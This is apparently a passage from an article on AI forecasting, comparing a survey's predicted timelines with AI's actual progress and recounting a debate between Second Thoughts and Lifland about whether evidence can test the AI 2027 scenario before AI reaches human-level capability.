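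AI is also mastering tasks in a different order than researchers expected. The December 2024 survey predicted high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task, by 2042, about 12 years before AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize rank. AI has already solved such a problem, but it still fails at most freelance projects. Although that forecast was about 28 years too late, it would be a mistake to subtract 28 years from the survey's other dates, because the researchers misjudged which tasks are hard for AI and some of those dates could be too early.

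One reader of Second Thoughts complained that *AI 2027* contains two stories, one in which AI improves steadily until early 2027 and another in which it then suddenly takes over most office work. A good grade for 2025 and 2026 is evidence only for the first story, and the forecast could still be wrong about the second.

Second Thoughts goes further and argues that people who expect an explosion and people who expect slow, complicated change will make similar predictions until AI is about as capable as humans. Lifland disagrees. He expects a good deal of evidence before then, but thinks researchers will have to look for it deliberately and interpret it carefully. He worries that many people won't change their minds, because no single result will be obvious enough to force them to.
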